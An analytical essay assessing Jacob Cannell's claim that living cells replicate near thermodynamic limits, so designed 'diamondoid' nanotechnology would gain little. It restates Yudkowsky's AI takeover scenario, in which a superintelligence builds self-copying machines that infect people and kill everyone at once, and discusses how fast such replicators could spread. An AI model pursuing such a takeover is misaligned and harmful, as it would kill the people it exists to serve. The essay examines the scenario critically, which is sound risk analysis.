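# Jacob Cannell's argument that diamondoid nanotechnology would gain little over biology

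## What did Yudkowsky describe, and what does Cannell deny?

Molecular nanotechnology is the idea of building machines and materials by placing individual atoms and molecules according to a design. Nobody has yet built a factory that does this, but the idea has long featured in arguments about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and one of the first people to argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, has used it since at least 2013 to illustrate what a mind far more capable than a human one could make. Jacob Cannell, who runs vast.ai, a marketplace for renting computing power, and has spent years studying neuroscience, deep learning and graphics-chip programming, thinks the illustration fails on physical grounds. He argues that living cells are already self-copying machines of this sort and already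 work at close to the least energy physics permits, so even a superintelligence could not design anything much better.

### The scenario and its two jobs

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to be lethal. In this scenario, a superintelligence arranges the construction of microscopic machines that Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". They run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They spread around the world unseen, settle in human bodies and all strike at the same moment, so people don't learn of the conflict until they have lost it.

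"Bacteria" is a loose comparison based on size and self-copying. Yudkowsky and the advocates of nanotechnology use "diamondoid" to mean stiff material with a dense network of strong covalent bonds, as in diamond. Chemists use the word more narrowly, for a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

Yudkowsky's scenario is what he calls a "lower-bound model", not a forecast. He claims that earlier analysis has already established a minimum of what nanotechnology could do, that this minimum would be enough to kill everyone, and that a superintelligence would be capable of at least as much, perhaps by a method nobody has thought of. Showing that an AI would probably choose some other weapon therefore does little to weaken his argument. Cannell tries to show that the supposed minimum is itself out of reach, which would weaken it more.

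Nanotechnology has two separate roles in Yudkowsky's thinking. One is to let an AI attack, and then keep operating, without human industry. An AI that killed everyone by ordinary means would lose the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep it running. Machines that grow from air and sunlight would remove that dependence, and Yudkowsky cites them to support the claim that a powerful enough mind could reach overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure".

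The other job is to make the AI itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sketched a machine that first improves by rewriting its own software and by buying or stealing time on other people's computers. By the time those gains run out it is clever enough to develop molecular nanotechnology, with which it starts building "much faster processors". New chip factories take years to build, so a shortcut of this kind matters a good deal to anyone who expects a fast takeoff, or "foom": a rise from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI within days to months. (Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, takes Yudkowsky to mean days or even hours.)

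In the comments under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), the April post that contains the argument about cells, Cannell roughly estimated the hardware an AI would need to overpower humanity. He assumed that matching one human brain takes ten graphics processors (GPUs) and 10 kilowatts, and that overpowering humanity takes the equivalent of 10 billion brains. The AI would then need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, several times the rate at which humanity uses energy of every kind. Cannell understands Yudkowsky to expect a millionfold improvement from nanotechnology, which would reduce the requirement to 100,000 GPUs and 100 megawatts, or one large data centre. On these assumptions, the project is feasible only with nanotechnology. The weak point is the assumption of 10 billion brains. One commenter thought it too high by at least five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000). With that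 correction, the AI would need a million GPUs and one gigawatt, about the output of a single power plant, even without nanotechnology.

### Drexler's machines

Yudkowsky's confidence about the minimum comes largely from Eric Drexler, an engineer whose book *Nanosystems* (1992) tried to calculate what very small machines could do. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Cells make proteins in a more orderly way, using molecular machines called ribosomes to join amino acids in the order that genes specify. Drexler proposed to go further with mechanosynthesis, in which a tiny device would hold reactive parts and bring them together exactly where a bond should form. Such devices could in principle make gears, computers or more devices like themselves.

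Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe Drexler's work favourably in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, an online supplement to their book about AI risk. One design in Drexler's style, a planetary gear, has about 3,500 atoms, compared with around 10,000 in a molecule of haemoglobin. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that Drexler calculated cautiously. For instance, he analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 rods were easier to analyse than electronics at that scale. They say factories of Drexler's type could double in number every hour, but note that some organisms double faster. On this estimate, any advantage over fast-growing bacteria would have to lie in what the machines are made of and what else they could make.

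### Least energy, trade-offs, and strong and weak nanotechnology

Cannell's reply uses the Landauer limit, which is the least heat any device can release when it erases one bit of information (a single yes-or-no choice). The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Copying one memory cell into another erases the bit the second cell held, so it releases at least this much heat. Refrigerating a computer saves no energy overall, because the refrigerator uses at least as much as the colder computer saves, but a computer in naturally cold surroundings does use less.

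No useful device runs at the Landauer limit. In an earlier post, *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell explains that the simple formula for the limit holds only for a switch that is wrong half the time or takes infinitely long to flip. Cannell estimates that a bit that must withstand thermal noise needs between about 0.1 and 1 electronvolt, or very roughly five to fifty times the limit.

Cannell applies the same physics to building things. A cell, or one of Drexler's machines, fixes disordered parts in one specific arrangement. This amounts to writing information, and the new arrangement replaces the old one as a copied bit replaces the previous contents of a memory. Construction therefore also requires a minimum amount of energy.

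A design is Pareto-optimal when nobody can improve it on one measure without making it worse on another. Cannell's example of a design that is not Pareto-optimal is a 32-nanometre chip process, an older manufacturing technology that later processes beat in nearly every respect. Pareto optimality is different from closeness to an energy minimum. A racing car may be Pareto-optimal and still burn a lot of fuel, because its designers accepted higher fuel use to gain speed. Cannell claims both properties for cells and often switches between them within a single sentence.

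Cannell introduced the terms strong and weak nanotechnology in forum comments. Strong nanotechnology means artificial cells that do everything living cells do but orders of magnitude better, especially copying themselves much faster and with much less energy. An example would be an artificial microbe that multiplied using a hundredth of the energy a bacterium needs. Weak nanotechnology is another name for bioengineering, such as altering a bacterium's genes so that it produces human insulin.

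### Cannell's argument in steps

Cannell makes the argument in one short section of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, headed "Moore room at the Bottom". The heading is a pun on Moore's law, the decades-long shrinking of transistors, and "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on miniaturisation. In the list below, a replicator is any system, living or designed, that builds copies of itself from its surroundings.

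1. Energy efficiency is the dominant constraint on replicators.
2. Living cells already copy their DNA, and rearrange matter in general, at close to the minimum energy.
3. So no designed replicator can be much more energy-efficient than a cell.
4. So strong nanotechnology is not available to an AI, however intelligent the AI is.

Cannell supports the opening premise by describing nanotechnology as "fundamentally robotic". It moves matter irreversibly from one arrangement to another, and every move uses energy. A contributor to the forum thread *Will nanotech/biotech be what leads to AI doom* makes nearly the same case but adds a constraint, the amount of information a machine can store in a given space, and holds that cells are near that physical limit too.

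Cannell bases his empirical premise, the one about cells, on calculations about DNA copying and the bacterium *E. coli*. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, writing on If Anyone Builds It that organisms are "nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength". Cannell's argument concerns only energy, while most of Yudkowsky's arguments for the opposing view concern strength, in particular the weak forces that hold proteins in shape.

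If cells work near the minimum energy, the third step follows almost automatically, since no machine can use less than the minimum. The conclusion is harder to reach, because Cannell's own definition of strong nanotechnology includes copying much faster, and a machine might be faster or tougher than a cell while using the same energy. The conclusion would follow if energy dominates everything else. It would also follow if cells are Pareto-optimal, because then any gain in speed would mean sacrificing something else the replicator needs. Cannell asserts both premises without deriving them.

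In the comments, Cannell supports Pareto optimality with a general trust in evolution. He considers evolution a better designer than humans and concludes that people who think they have found a flaw in its work are usually wrong. One of his examples is the vertebrate retina, where the nerves lie in front of the light-detecting cells. He says this layout turned out to be optimal. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same retina as an example of evolution blundering, because the nerves have to leave the eye through a hole, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their nerves run behind the detectors. The retina is weak evidence for either side. A blind spot is a real disadvantage, but it does not show that another layout would be better overall, and even an optimal retina would not show that cells are unbeatable.

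Cannell's denial is also narrower than the post's title suggests. He expects AI to become much smarter than people, calls it the dominant risk to humanity and puts the chance of doom at perhaps 5% to 10%. He accepts that an AI could kill many people with engineered viruses, but thinks it would be very hard to wipe out humanity that way. *Will nanotech/biotech be what leads to AI doom* similarly disputes "sci-fi hard nanotech, like grey goo" (machines that turn everything around them into copies of themselves), but not dangerous biotechnology.

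### The brain efficiency thesis

Cannell's argument about cells is part of his broader view that biology in general is close to physical limits, which he first argued for the brain. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that a brain uses roughly 500,000 times the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows for computing at body temperature, a gap that Cannell rounds to six orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky reasoned from the age of biological parts. ATP synthase, the rotating enzyme that makes the cell's main energy-carrying molecule, is more than 1.5 billion years old, and all metabolism depends on it; he allows that it may be close to 100% efficient. Neurons evolved later, and they pump thousands of ions back across their membranes to prepare for each new signal. Yudkowsky therefore already grants that evolution can reach the limit in an old and vital component, and the two disagree over how many of life's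 other components are like that one.

Cannell answers that Yudkowsky picked the wrong minimum. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, does something closer to multiplying two graded quantities than to flipping one switch. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimates that a multiplication with 8 bits of precision takes about 100,000 charge carriers. At roughly 0.1 electronvolt each, the brain's synapses then need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and signals along its wiring need up to about 1 watt more. The brain runs on around 10 watts by Cannell's figure, which is within about an order of magnitude of the limit. This result depends heavily on the assumption of 8 bits. Cannell concedes that most synapses are less precise and that a typical synapse's minimum could be several orders of magnitude lower, but he argues that the precise ones dominate the total. The forum user DaemonicSigil (2023) disputed the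 whole analysis in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, within weeks of the April post.

The brain thesis bears mainly on nanotechnology's second use, building better computers. If brains are a million times less efficient than they could be, hardware can keep improving by about that factor after AI matches the brain. Cannell estimates that this improvement would take two decades at the usual rate of progress, though a self-improving AI might achieve it much faster. If brains are already close to the limit, little improvement remains after AI matches them, and takeoff is slower. Cannell says he would be more inclined to agree with Yudkowsky if nanotechnology could easily produce computers a million times more efficient than the brain. But the brain thesis is independent of the thesis about cells, since neurons could turn out to be inefficient at computing even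 if bacteria are excellent at replicating.

Reversible computing is the one known way, in theory, to get below the Landauer limit, because it avoids the heat produced by erasing information. Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a reversible design in the 1990s and calculated 10,000 times less heat per operation than Drexler had estimated in *Nanosystems*, although Yudkowsky and Soares note that the assumptions were less cautious. Cannell regards reversible computers as impractical for the near future and irrelevant to machines meant to rearrange matter permanently. When a commenter objected that such strong claims had to cover every kind of computing, he replied that he was arguing against a takeoff starting soon on ordinary hardware and didn't need to rule out all future technology. That reply limits his thesis about the brain to the near term. He puts no such limit on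 his claim about replicators, writing that no superintelligence will ever greatly improve on the energy efficiency of biology "unless/until they can rewrite the laws of physics".

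## Do cells copy themselves at close to the minimum energy?

Cannell's premise about cells compares the energy a cell uses to copy itself with the least energy any process could use to do so. Biologists know roughly how much energy cells use, but the minimum is much harder to estimate because it depends on how much order a new cell contains and, in Cannell's view, on how low the copying error rate must be.

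### Why building something releases heat

Cannell illustrates why construction counts as erasing information by imagining a machine that writes a picture, such as the Mona Lisa, onto a grid of atoms that each hold one bit. The machine could keep a record of the grid's old pattern, but it would then collect as many junk bits as it wrote and soon run out of room. Otherwise, it must release the old disorder into its surroundings as heat. The same applies to a cell making a protein, because it joins loose amino acids in one particular order when they could have joined in any order.

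Another participant in the forum discussion did not see how a bit could move into the environment. Cannell's answer amounts to the second law of thermodynamics. Total entropy, a measure of disorder, cannot decrease, so if it falls in the grid, it must rise by at least as much elsewhere.

*The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) uses a general formula for this minimum. The least work that can turn a disordered set of parts into an ordered one is kT(S₀ − S₁), where S₀ is the entropy before and S₁ the entropy after. If there are N equally likely arrangements at the start and only one at the end, the minimum is kT ln N. For a single bit, N is 2, which gives the Landauer limit. Specifying one DNA base out of four takes two bits, and specifying one amino acid out of twenty takes about 4.3 bits.

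The formula assumes that all the arrangements have the same energy. A replicator that builds itself from carbon dioxide must supply the chemical energy stored in its new bonds as well as the energy needed to order the parts.

### What single steps cost

ATP supplies the energy for most of these steps. Cannell puts the energy from breaking down one ATP at 10⁻¹⁹ joules, "or roughly 1 eV", though 10⁻¹⁹ joules is about 0.6 electronvolts. He considers 1 electronvolt the practical minimum for a reliable operation. He says a cell uses one ATP to read a DNA base into RNA, and one ATP to write a bit by attaching a chemical tag to its DNA.

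A biomedical engineering student in the same discussion pointed out that one ATP carries almost 30 times the Landauer limit, which seemed to leave room for a tenfold improvement. Since a base holds two bits, the gap per bit is only about half as large. The student doubted that anyone would manage to copy DNA into RNA with a tenth of the energy, and agreed with Cannell on that narrow point with about 75% confidence.

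Kempes and colleagues compared the energy cells use for two of their main copying jobs with the minimum required. A ribosome uses four ATP to add one amino acid to a protein, about 26 times the minimum. DNA copying is Cannell's leading example of a process near the limit, but by their estimate copying one base takes twelve ATP, about 165 times the minimum.

The count probably makes cells look less efficient than they are. It covers only the choice of the right letter at each position and leaves out the work of gathering molecules that were drifting in three dimensions. To allow for part of that work, Kempes and colleagues also calculated the minimum with every molecule treated as distinguishable from every other. This raises the minimum by a factor of 1.6 for proteins and about ten for DNA, so cells use around 16 times this higher minimum for both.

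Small cells are less efficient than these figures suggest. The smallest bacteria spend so much of their protein-making on replacing damaged proteins that each amino acid they keep takes over ten times as much energy as in the largest bacteria. Kempes and colleagues call the ribosome's efficiency astonishing, but they think it conceivable that evolution, or a different origin of life, could have produced a more efficient process. They also cite an estimate that synapses run at 100,000 to 100 million times the Landauer limit, which fits Yudkowsky's view that old components such as ribosomes are much closer to the limit than neurons are.

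### Does reliability raise the minimum?

Cannell replied to the student that reliable operations need more energy than the Landauer limit, a point he had already made about the brain. By his figures, a switch that uses 0.1 electronvolts fails about 1% of the time, so he puts the practical limit at about 1 electronvolt.

At 1 electronvolt per bit, copying a DNA base should take at least 2 electronvolts. Cells use about 6, which is 3 times the minimum rather than 165 times. By the same measure, adding an amino acid to a protein should take at least 4.3 electronvolts, but ribosomes use about 2. Cannell's formula allows this because ribosomes make far more mistakes than a computer chip, so they need less energy. Still, 1 electronvolt per bit can't be a general minimum for cells if ribosomes use less than that.

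In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil argues that Cannell confuses the energy that holds a bit in place with the energy lost in erasing it. A high energy barrier between two states protects a bit from thermal noise, but changing the bit doesn't have to use up energy equal to the barrier's full height. One of Cannell's sources for the higher figure is a paper by Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing. In the relevant passage, Frank assumes that a device loses all the energy it uses to represent a bit, but later in the paper he discusses devices that recover some of it.

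DaemonicSigil then tested the idea with a simulation in *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). A particle sits in one of two places with an energy wall between them. The usual way to erase the bit is to raise the energy of one place until the particle jumps the wall into the other, which used about 20 kT. Lowering the wall first and then slowly raising one side takes less energy, because random thermal motion usually carries the particle across before that side gets very high, so the machine seldom has to lift the particle far. This method used about 0.81 kT, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.69 kT, with an error rate of one in 10¹⁵. But it was slow, taking around 1,200 times the basic timescale on which the particle jumps between neighbouring states.

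Cannell replied that something has to move the wall reliably, so the missing energy loss must occur in a part of the machine that the simulation left out. DaemonicSigil answered that the wall moves in exactly the same way every time, so its motion carries no information and leaves nothing to erase. A spinning wheel with electric charges around its edge could move the wall. Cannell still thought the wheel would lose about an electronvolt per bit.

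Cannell quoted Frank as saying that any reliable irreversible device must lose about 1 electronvolt per operation, "full stop". Frank eventually commented that he had meant conventional designs that discard the signal's energy. He wrote that more complicated procedures can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer, and most analyses ignore the energy needs of the control machinery, which can be substantial.

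Physics World describes experiments on particles in double wells in which the average heat per erasure came close to the Landauer limit, although a single erasure can release much more. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) shows that when a procedure's controls follow the same course forwards and backwards in time, the heat can far exceed the Landauer limit and grows without bound as errors disappear. It proposes using procedures that lack this symmetry.

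So 1 electronvolt is a fair estimate for fast, conventional devices, but it isn't a law of physics, and Cannell needs one to support his claim that no superintelligence will ever do much better than cells. His point that copying is irreversible doesn't answer the objection, because DaemonicSigil's procedure does erase the bit. But a replicator that used this procedure would have to work more slowly or carry more machinery. So the objection weakens the claim that cells are near the minimum energy more than it weakens the claim that they are Pareto-optimal.

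### Counting the bits in a bacterium

Cannell also makes an estimate for the whole cell, using figures from *Science and Engineering Beyond Moore's Law*, a paper on the future of computing by Cavin and colleagues. An *E. coli* bacterium runs on about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ watts and takes 2,400 seconds (40 minutes) to copy itself. It therefore releases about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per copy, enough to erase about 10¹¹ bits at the Landauer limit. If building a new bacterium does require putting 10¹¹ bits in order, *E. coli* uses about the minimum energy possible.

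The result depends almost entirely on which details of the new cell have to be right:

| What the cell must get right | Bits | Minimum heat (joules) | Actual heat ÷ minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The DNA sequence, once | about 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10,000 |
| Every amino acid in every protein | about 4 × 10⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 30 |
| The position of every atom | about 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1 |

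The genome has about 4.6 million base pairs, at two bits each, but a cell has to do more than copy these instructions. Each protein molecule needs its own amino acids in the right order, so the cell must spend energy ordering them for every copy, even if it already contains a thousand identical ones. The middle row is therefore the most sensible of the three for a real bacterium. It leaves out fats, RNA and the work of gathering loose molecules, and including any of these would narrow the gap.

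The bottom row caused the most argument. Cavin and colleagues treat atoms as the building blocks and allow 32 bits for each atom's position. One commenter calculated that their formula gives about half a terabyte, or 4 × 10¹² bits, and called this absurd. The commenter argued that a bacterium only has to work and needn't reproduce the exact state of every atom. Cannell defended the method but agreed that the numbers were too high, by "one or a few" orders of magnitude. He said that some parts, notably DNA, need atomic precision, while others, such as the cell wall, have some leeway.

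The commenter has the stronger argument. Erasing 4 × 10¹² bits would release at least 35 times as much heat as the cell could release under Cannell's figures. A bacterium therefore can't be putting that many bits in order, and most of the detail in the count must be detail it never has to control. Cavin and colleagues chose 10¹¹ bits as a conservative figure, from a range of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ based on measurements of heat. Cannell also cites the cell's energy use as evidence that its information content is around 10¹¹ bits, but energy use can only give an upper limit on the number of bits and can't show that the cell reaches it.

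The student raised a different problem. A cell holds the same information several times over, in DNA, RNA and proteins, so a designed machine might manage with fewer copies and use less energy. Cannell compared this to calling a graphics chip redundant because the same bits appear in its memory, wires and circuits. He separates the efficiency of the parts from the efficiency of the design. Two chips built from identical switches can add the same numbers even if one uses 100,000 switches and the other uses 100 million. He thinks *E. coli* is efficient in both ways, and he challenged critics to say how a cell with far fewer bits could do everything *E. coli* does.

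Nobody in the discussion produced such a design. But the table gives the minimum for building a bacterium, and a replicator made of other materials could have a lower one, even if *E. coli* were at its own minimum. Another commenter, who broadly supported Cannell, noted that such a machine might need fewer atoms or bonds, or might start from more complex ready-made molecules.

### England's bound on self-replication

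The physicist Jeremy England tried to avoid counting bits altogether. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, starts from the fact that the basic motions of particles can run backwards as well as forwards. The more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to run in reverse. A bacterium almost never turns back into the food it was made from, so its growth must release a good deal of heat. England's inequality is

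Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Q is the average heat released in making one copy, and ΔS is the change in entropy of the cell and its food, in units of Boltzmann's constant. The growth rate g is how often each replicator makes a copy, and δ is how often a copy turns back into its original ingredients.

Nobody can measure δ for a bacterium. England substituted an event he considered more likely, in which water spontaneously breaks every peptide bond (the link between two amino acids) in the cell within one 20-minute division. He estimated that an *E. coli* has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each would normally last for centuries. The resulting minimum is 42 kT of heat per bond. *E. coli* releases about 220 kT per bond, a little over five times as much. England's 2012 draft used a stricter estimate of the chance of reversal and put the ratio below three. Cannell cites the published result,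 "less than six times", as support for his premise.

England's 220 kT per bond comes to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules per division, more than four times the figure Cannell used for the whole cell. With England's figure, the gap for amino acids in the table grows from about 30-fold to about 130-fold, and the gap is still about fivefold when every atom is counted.

The inequality also gives little support to a limit on how fast bacteria can grow. Growth rate appears inside a logarithm, so a bacterium that divided a thousand times faster would need only about 7 kT more per bond, bringing the total to 49 kT. England said that bacteria could grow dramatically faster without breaking the second law.

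Durability raises the minimum in the same way, because a copy that lasts longer has a smaller δ. England's example is a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years. Its minimum is 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that drives it releases about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so England concludes that the same reaction could not drive DNA to copy itself that fast. By this reasoning, a diamondoid replicator would need more energy than a cell. If its bonds lasted a million times longer than peptide bonds, the minimum would rise by about 14 kT per bond, or a third.

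However, Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the inequality doesn't support these conclusions. England's δ refers to a copy turning back into exactly what it was made from, but the decay rates he used are for a copy breaking down into waste. These are separate chemical processes, and either can be faster. In England's RNA example, reversal can take as little as a minute per nucleotide if the right chemical is plentiful, while breakdown by water takes about four years. England had assumed that breakdown was faster.

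England's formula requires a replicator to grow at a fixed rate per copy and to turn back into its ingredients at a fixed rate per copy. Kolchinsky also shows that it can't do both. If an existing copy helps make another, then a copy also helps unmake another when the reaction runs backwards, so the reverse rate rises faster than the number of copies. Real organisms can grow and die at steady rates because they don't die by reversing the reactions that made them.

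*E. coli* cells actually die at a rate of about one in 2,000 per generation. When Kolchinsky puts this rate into the inequality, the minimum heat for a whole new bacterium is 7.6 kT, less than the energy of a single ATP. The cell releases about 50 billion times that minimum. Kolchinsky uses the result to argue that we can't learn anything useful about the energy needed to build a replicator from its rate of decay into waste; he doesn't offer 7.6 kT as the true minimum. Saakian and Qian (2016), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, had already objected that death is "not an acceptable alternative" to true reversal. They also noted that an organism releases heat just by staying alive, so the heat from a dividing cell comes from upkeep as well as copying.

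The second law still requires some minimum energy, but we can't conclude from England's calculation that *E. coli* is within a factor of six of it. The argument about diamond fails for the same reason. Resistance to wear and chemical attack doesn't by itself make a structure take more energy to build.

One of England's smaller estimates avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how cells fall apart. He calculates that fixing a loose amino acid in a folded protein lowers its entropy by about 12 units. Choosing the right amino acid out of twenty accounts for another 3, and is the only part that Kempes and colleagues counted in their main estimate. The minimum is therefore roughly 15 kT per amino acid, and a ribosome uses about 75 kT. On that rough calculation, protein synthesis is within a factor of five of the limit, which makes it a much better example for Cannell than DNA copying.

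## If cells are near the limit, is dangerous nanotechnology ruled out?

If Cannell is right that everything inside cells runs on close to the least energy physics allows, a designed replicator could not do the same work with much less. But his conclusion that strong nanotechnology is out of reach for any AI also requires energy efficiency to matter more than anything else a designer might want from a microscopic machine, such as speed, toughness, a wider diet or the ability to do harm.

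### From low energy use to Pareto optimality

Low energy use alone doesn't make cells Pareto-optimal, so Cannell also needs evidence about the other measures, and there is a little. Noosphere89 (2022) asked on the forum LessWrong, *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* DirectedEvolution, the biomedical engineering student who argued with Cannell about ATP, answered with a study of bacterial shapes. The researchers simulated different shapes and scored them on swimming, following chemical trails and how easily a cell could build them. Curved rods swim fast. Long straight rods swim more slowly but resist random jostling, which helps them follow a trail. Spheres are probably the easiest to build. All but two of the species examined had shapes that no other shape beat on every measure.

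That supports Cannell's trust in evolution, but the study compared bacteria only with other possible bacteria, so it provides no evidence about machines made of different materials. DirectedEvolution added that people often avoid a biological trade-off by changing the conditions that cause it. A shape that takes too many resources to build in the wild may be practical in a factory tank full of food.

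Charlie Steiner, another participant, argued that evolution can reach only designs that a series of small, useful changes can produce from existing ones, and that the best design may be "way too weird to be found by evolution". Steiner's extreme example was that no animal gets energy from its food by nuclear fusion. Cannell replied that fusion may be impossible for a cell-sized machine that assembles itself from common elements. Cannell is probably right about fusion, but his reply doesn't address the general point that evolution can reach only some designs.

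### Whose goals count?

DirectedEvolution also objected that a machine able to do everything a cell does would have to be a cell, and that nobody designing a machine needs it to do all of that. On this view, a more natural question is whether a self-copying machine could produce biodiesel more efficiently than a genetically engineered *E. coli*. Cannell answered that human uses of biology are irrelevant because his claim concerns only biological goals.

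The answer fits his definition of strong nanotechnology, which compares artificial cells with living ones at the things living cells do. But it also narrows the conclusion, because an AI that wanted a weapon would have its own requirements, and a design that met them better than existing weapons might still be possible even if nobody can improve on bacteria.

Photosynthesis shows how much depends on the choice of goal. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised it as a case where human engineering beats biology. Byrnes compared plants with a solar cell that turns 39% of sunlight into electricity, wired to equipment that uses the electricity to split water with about 95% efficiency. Together they store about 37% of the sunlight as chemical energy. Cannell disputed the size of the gap, with figures for successive stages inside the plant:

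| What the plant has made | Share of sunlight stored | Human equipment ÷ plant |
|---|---:|---:|
| ATP and a similar energy carrier | up to 28% | about 1.3 |
| Sugar | about 9% | about 4 |
| Harvestable plant matter | 3–6% | about 6–12 |

Cannell's comparison uses the top row, and Byrnes's uses the bottom one. Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" would have to store the sun's energy in solid bodies, so the lower rows are more relevant to them. In those rows, plants do clearly worse than existing equipment. That equipment shows that plants are well short of the physical limit on using light, but it is made in factories and produces only hydrogen, so it isn't an example of a better replicator.

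A design can be inefficient and still be useful or dangerous. The forum user Vaniver pointed out to Cannell that a bird may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, but the jet is much faster and carries passengers. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo argues more generally that evolution tends to produce complex, efficient things even where a simple, inefficient design would serve human purposes almost as well, or better. A commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* noted that nuclear bombs are dangerous even though they release far less energy per kilogram than an antimatter bomb would.

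The comparison between jets and birds shows that technology can sometimes outdo efficient biology. It is less convincing for replicators, because a jet relies on refineries, airports and factories, whereas Yudkowsky's machines are supposed to manage without industry. They would have to find their own energy and make their own parts, as birds do. Their job would be easier than a bird's in one respect, since a weapon has to work only once and needn't survive thousands of generations of competition.

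### How fast could a replicator grow?

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher then at the company Zyvex, estimated how quickly such machines could spread if they ate living things and turned them into more replicators. He assumed that the simplest replicator would have about 70 million atoms and two of Drexler's robot arms, each placing about a million molecules a second. By his estimate, it could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

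Freitas thought early designs for these machines were unlikely to be much more efficient than enzymes, which have been "evolving for efficiency over eons". He allowed 100 megajoules for each kilogram of new machine, and put the figure for the living world at about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. His replicators would be faster than life because they would use energy faster. He expected designed machines to need 10⁵ to 10⁹ watts per cubic metre, compared with 10² to 10⁶ for living things.

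So if Drexler's arms would work, a replicator could copy itself about ten times as fast as any bacterium without being more energy-efficient than biology. Cannell included much faster copying in his definition of strong nanotechnology, and on this estimate premise 2 doesn't rule such copying out.

Energy isn't always the main constraint either. Freitas notes that a shortage of iron limits the growth of plankton in the open ocean. The diamondoid designs he examined contain so much sulphur that a machine feeding on living matter might take up to 41 times as long to collect enough, although a different design might need less.

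Cannell's emphasis on energy works much better for machines that live on air and sunlight, as Yudkowsky's would. Freitas calculates their copying time as

τ = 4ρER / (3feI)

where ρ is the machine's density, R its radius and E the energy needed to build a kilogram of it. The fraction of the surface that collects light is f, the efficiency of collection is e, and I is the strength of the sunlight. Halving the energy per kilogram halves the copying time. Smaller machines copy faster because they have more surface for their mass, but very small ones need a shield against ultraviolet light. Freitas's smallest practical design has a radius of 275 nanometres and takes about 46 minutes to copy itself. Cannell's figure for *E. coli* is 40 minutes.

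Better engineering could shorten the 46 minutes, but the energy required sets a limit. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram, because the diamond stores that much chemical energy. For a machine made mostly of diamond and grown from air, Freitas's 100 megajoules per kilogram could therefore fall by at most about two-thirds. Drexler suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might lose as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, but a machine growing from air would still need the 33 megajoules per kilogram stored in the diamond.

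A machine that copies itself no faster than a bacterium could still be dangerous. Freitas calculates that one such machine could have enough descendants within two days to block out the sky, ignoring the time they would need to spread around the world. Bacteria could in theory multiply on a similar scale, but they run out of food and other organisms eat them. The danger of an airborne replicator depends heavily on whether anything stops it, and we can learn little about that from its energy efficiency.

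Waste heat sets another limit. Machines that released 100 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram would have to take around 20 months to eat the whole biosphere if the warming were to stay at about 4°C. The final doubling alone would need about 12 days to avoid boiling the water in their food. If they released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, that doubling could take about 17 minutes. Cannell's premise implies that this very fast version of "grey goo" isn't possible.

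But Yudkowsky's machines don't need to eat the biosphere. In one of Freitas's examples, with the average temperature of the Earth's surface capped at 27°C, waste heat starts to slow growth only when the machines' total mass reaches 50 billion kilograms, or about 6 kilograms for every person alive. An attacker could stop copying long before then. Freitas distinguishes attacks meant to convert living matter from attacks meant only to destroy it, and recommends constant monitoring so that defenders can catch a purely destructive attack while the machines are still multiplying.

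### Reversible computing

In the 2022 discussion, Noosphere89 also questioned whether the energy limit applies to every possible machine. He or she argued that Cannell had assumed ordinary computing, and that reversible or quantum computers could save 15 orders of magnitude. The estimate came from the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which gives the shortest time in which a system with a certain amount of energy can change from one state to a completely different one. This is the wrong comparison, because the Landauer limit concerns energy lost as heat, which the theorem doesn't limit.

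Cannell's more basic reply was that a reversible computer can swap the contents of two memory cells but can't copy one over the other. A replicator has to write copies into the material around it, whatever kind of computer it contains.

This is a good answer for assembly, but it covers only the ordering of the finished product. A machine might also do a great deal of computing to decide where each part goes, and reversible circuits could in principle do that computing with less energy. Cannell thinks such circuits are very unlikely to work in something the size of a cell at room temperature, because there is too much random motion.

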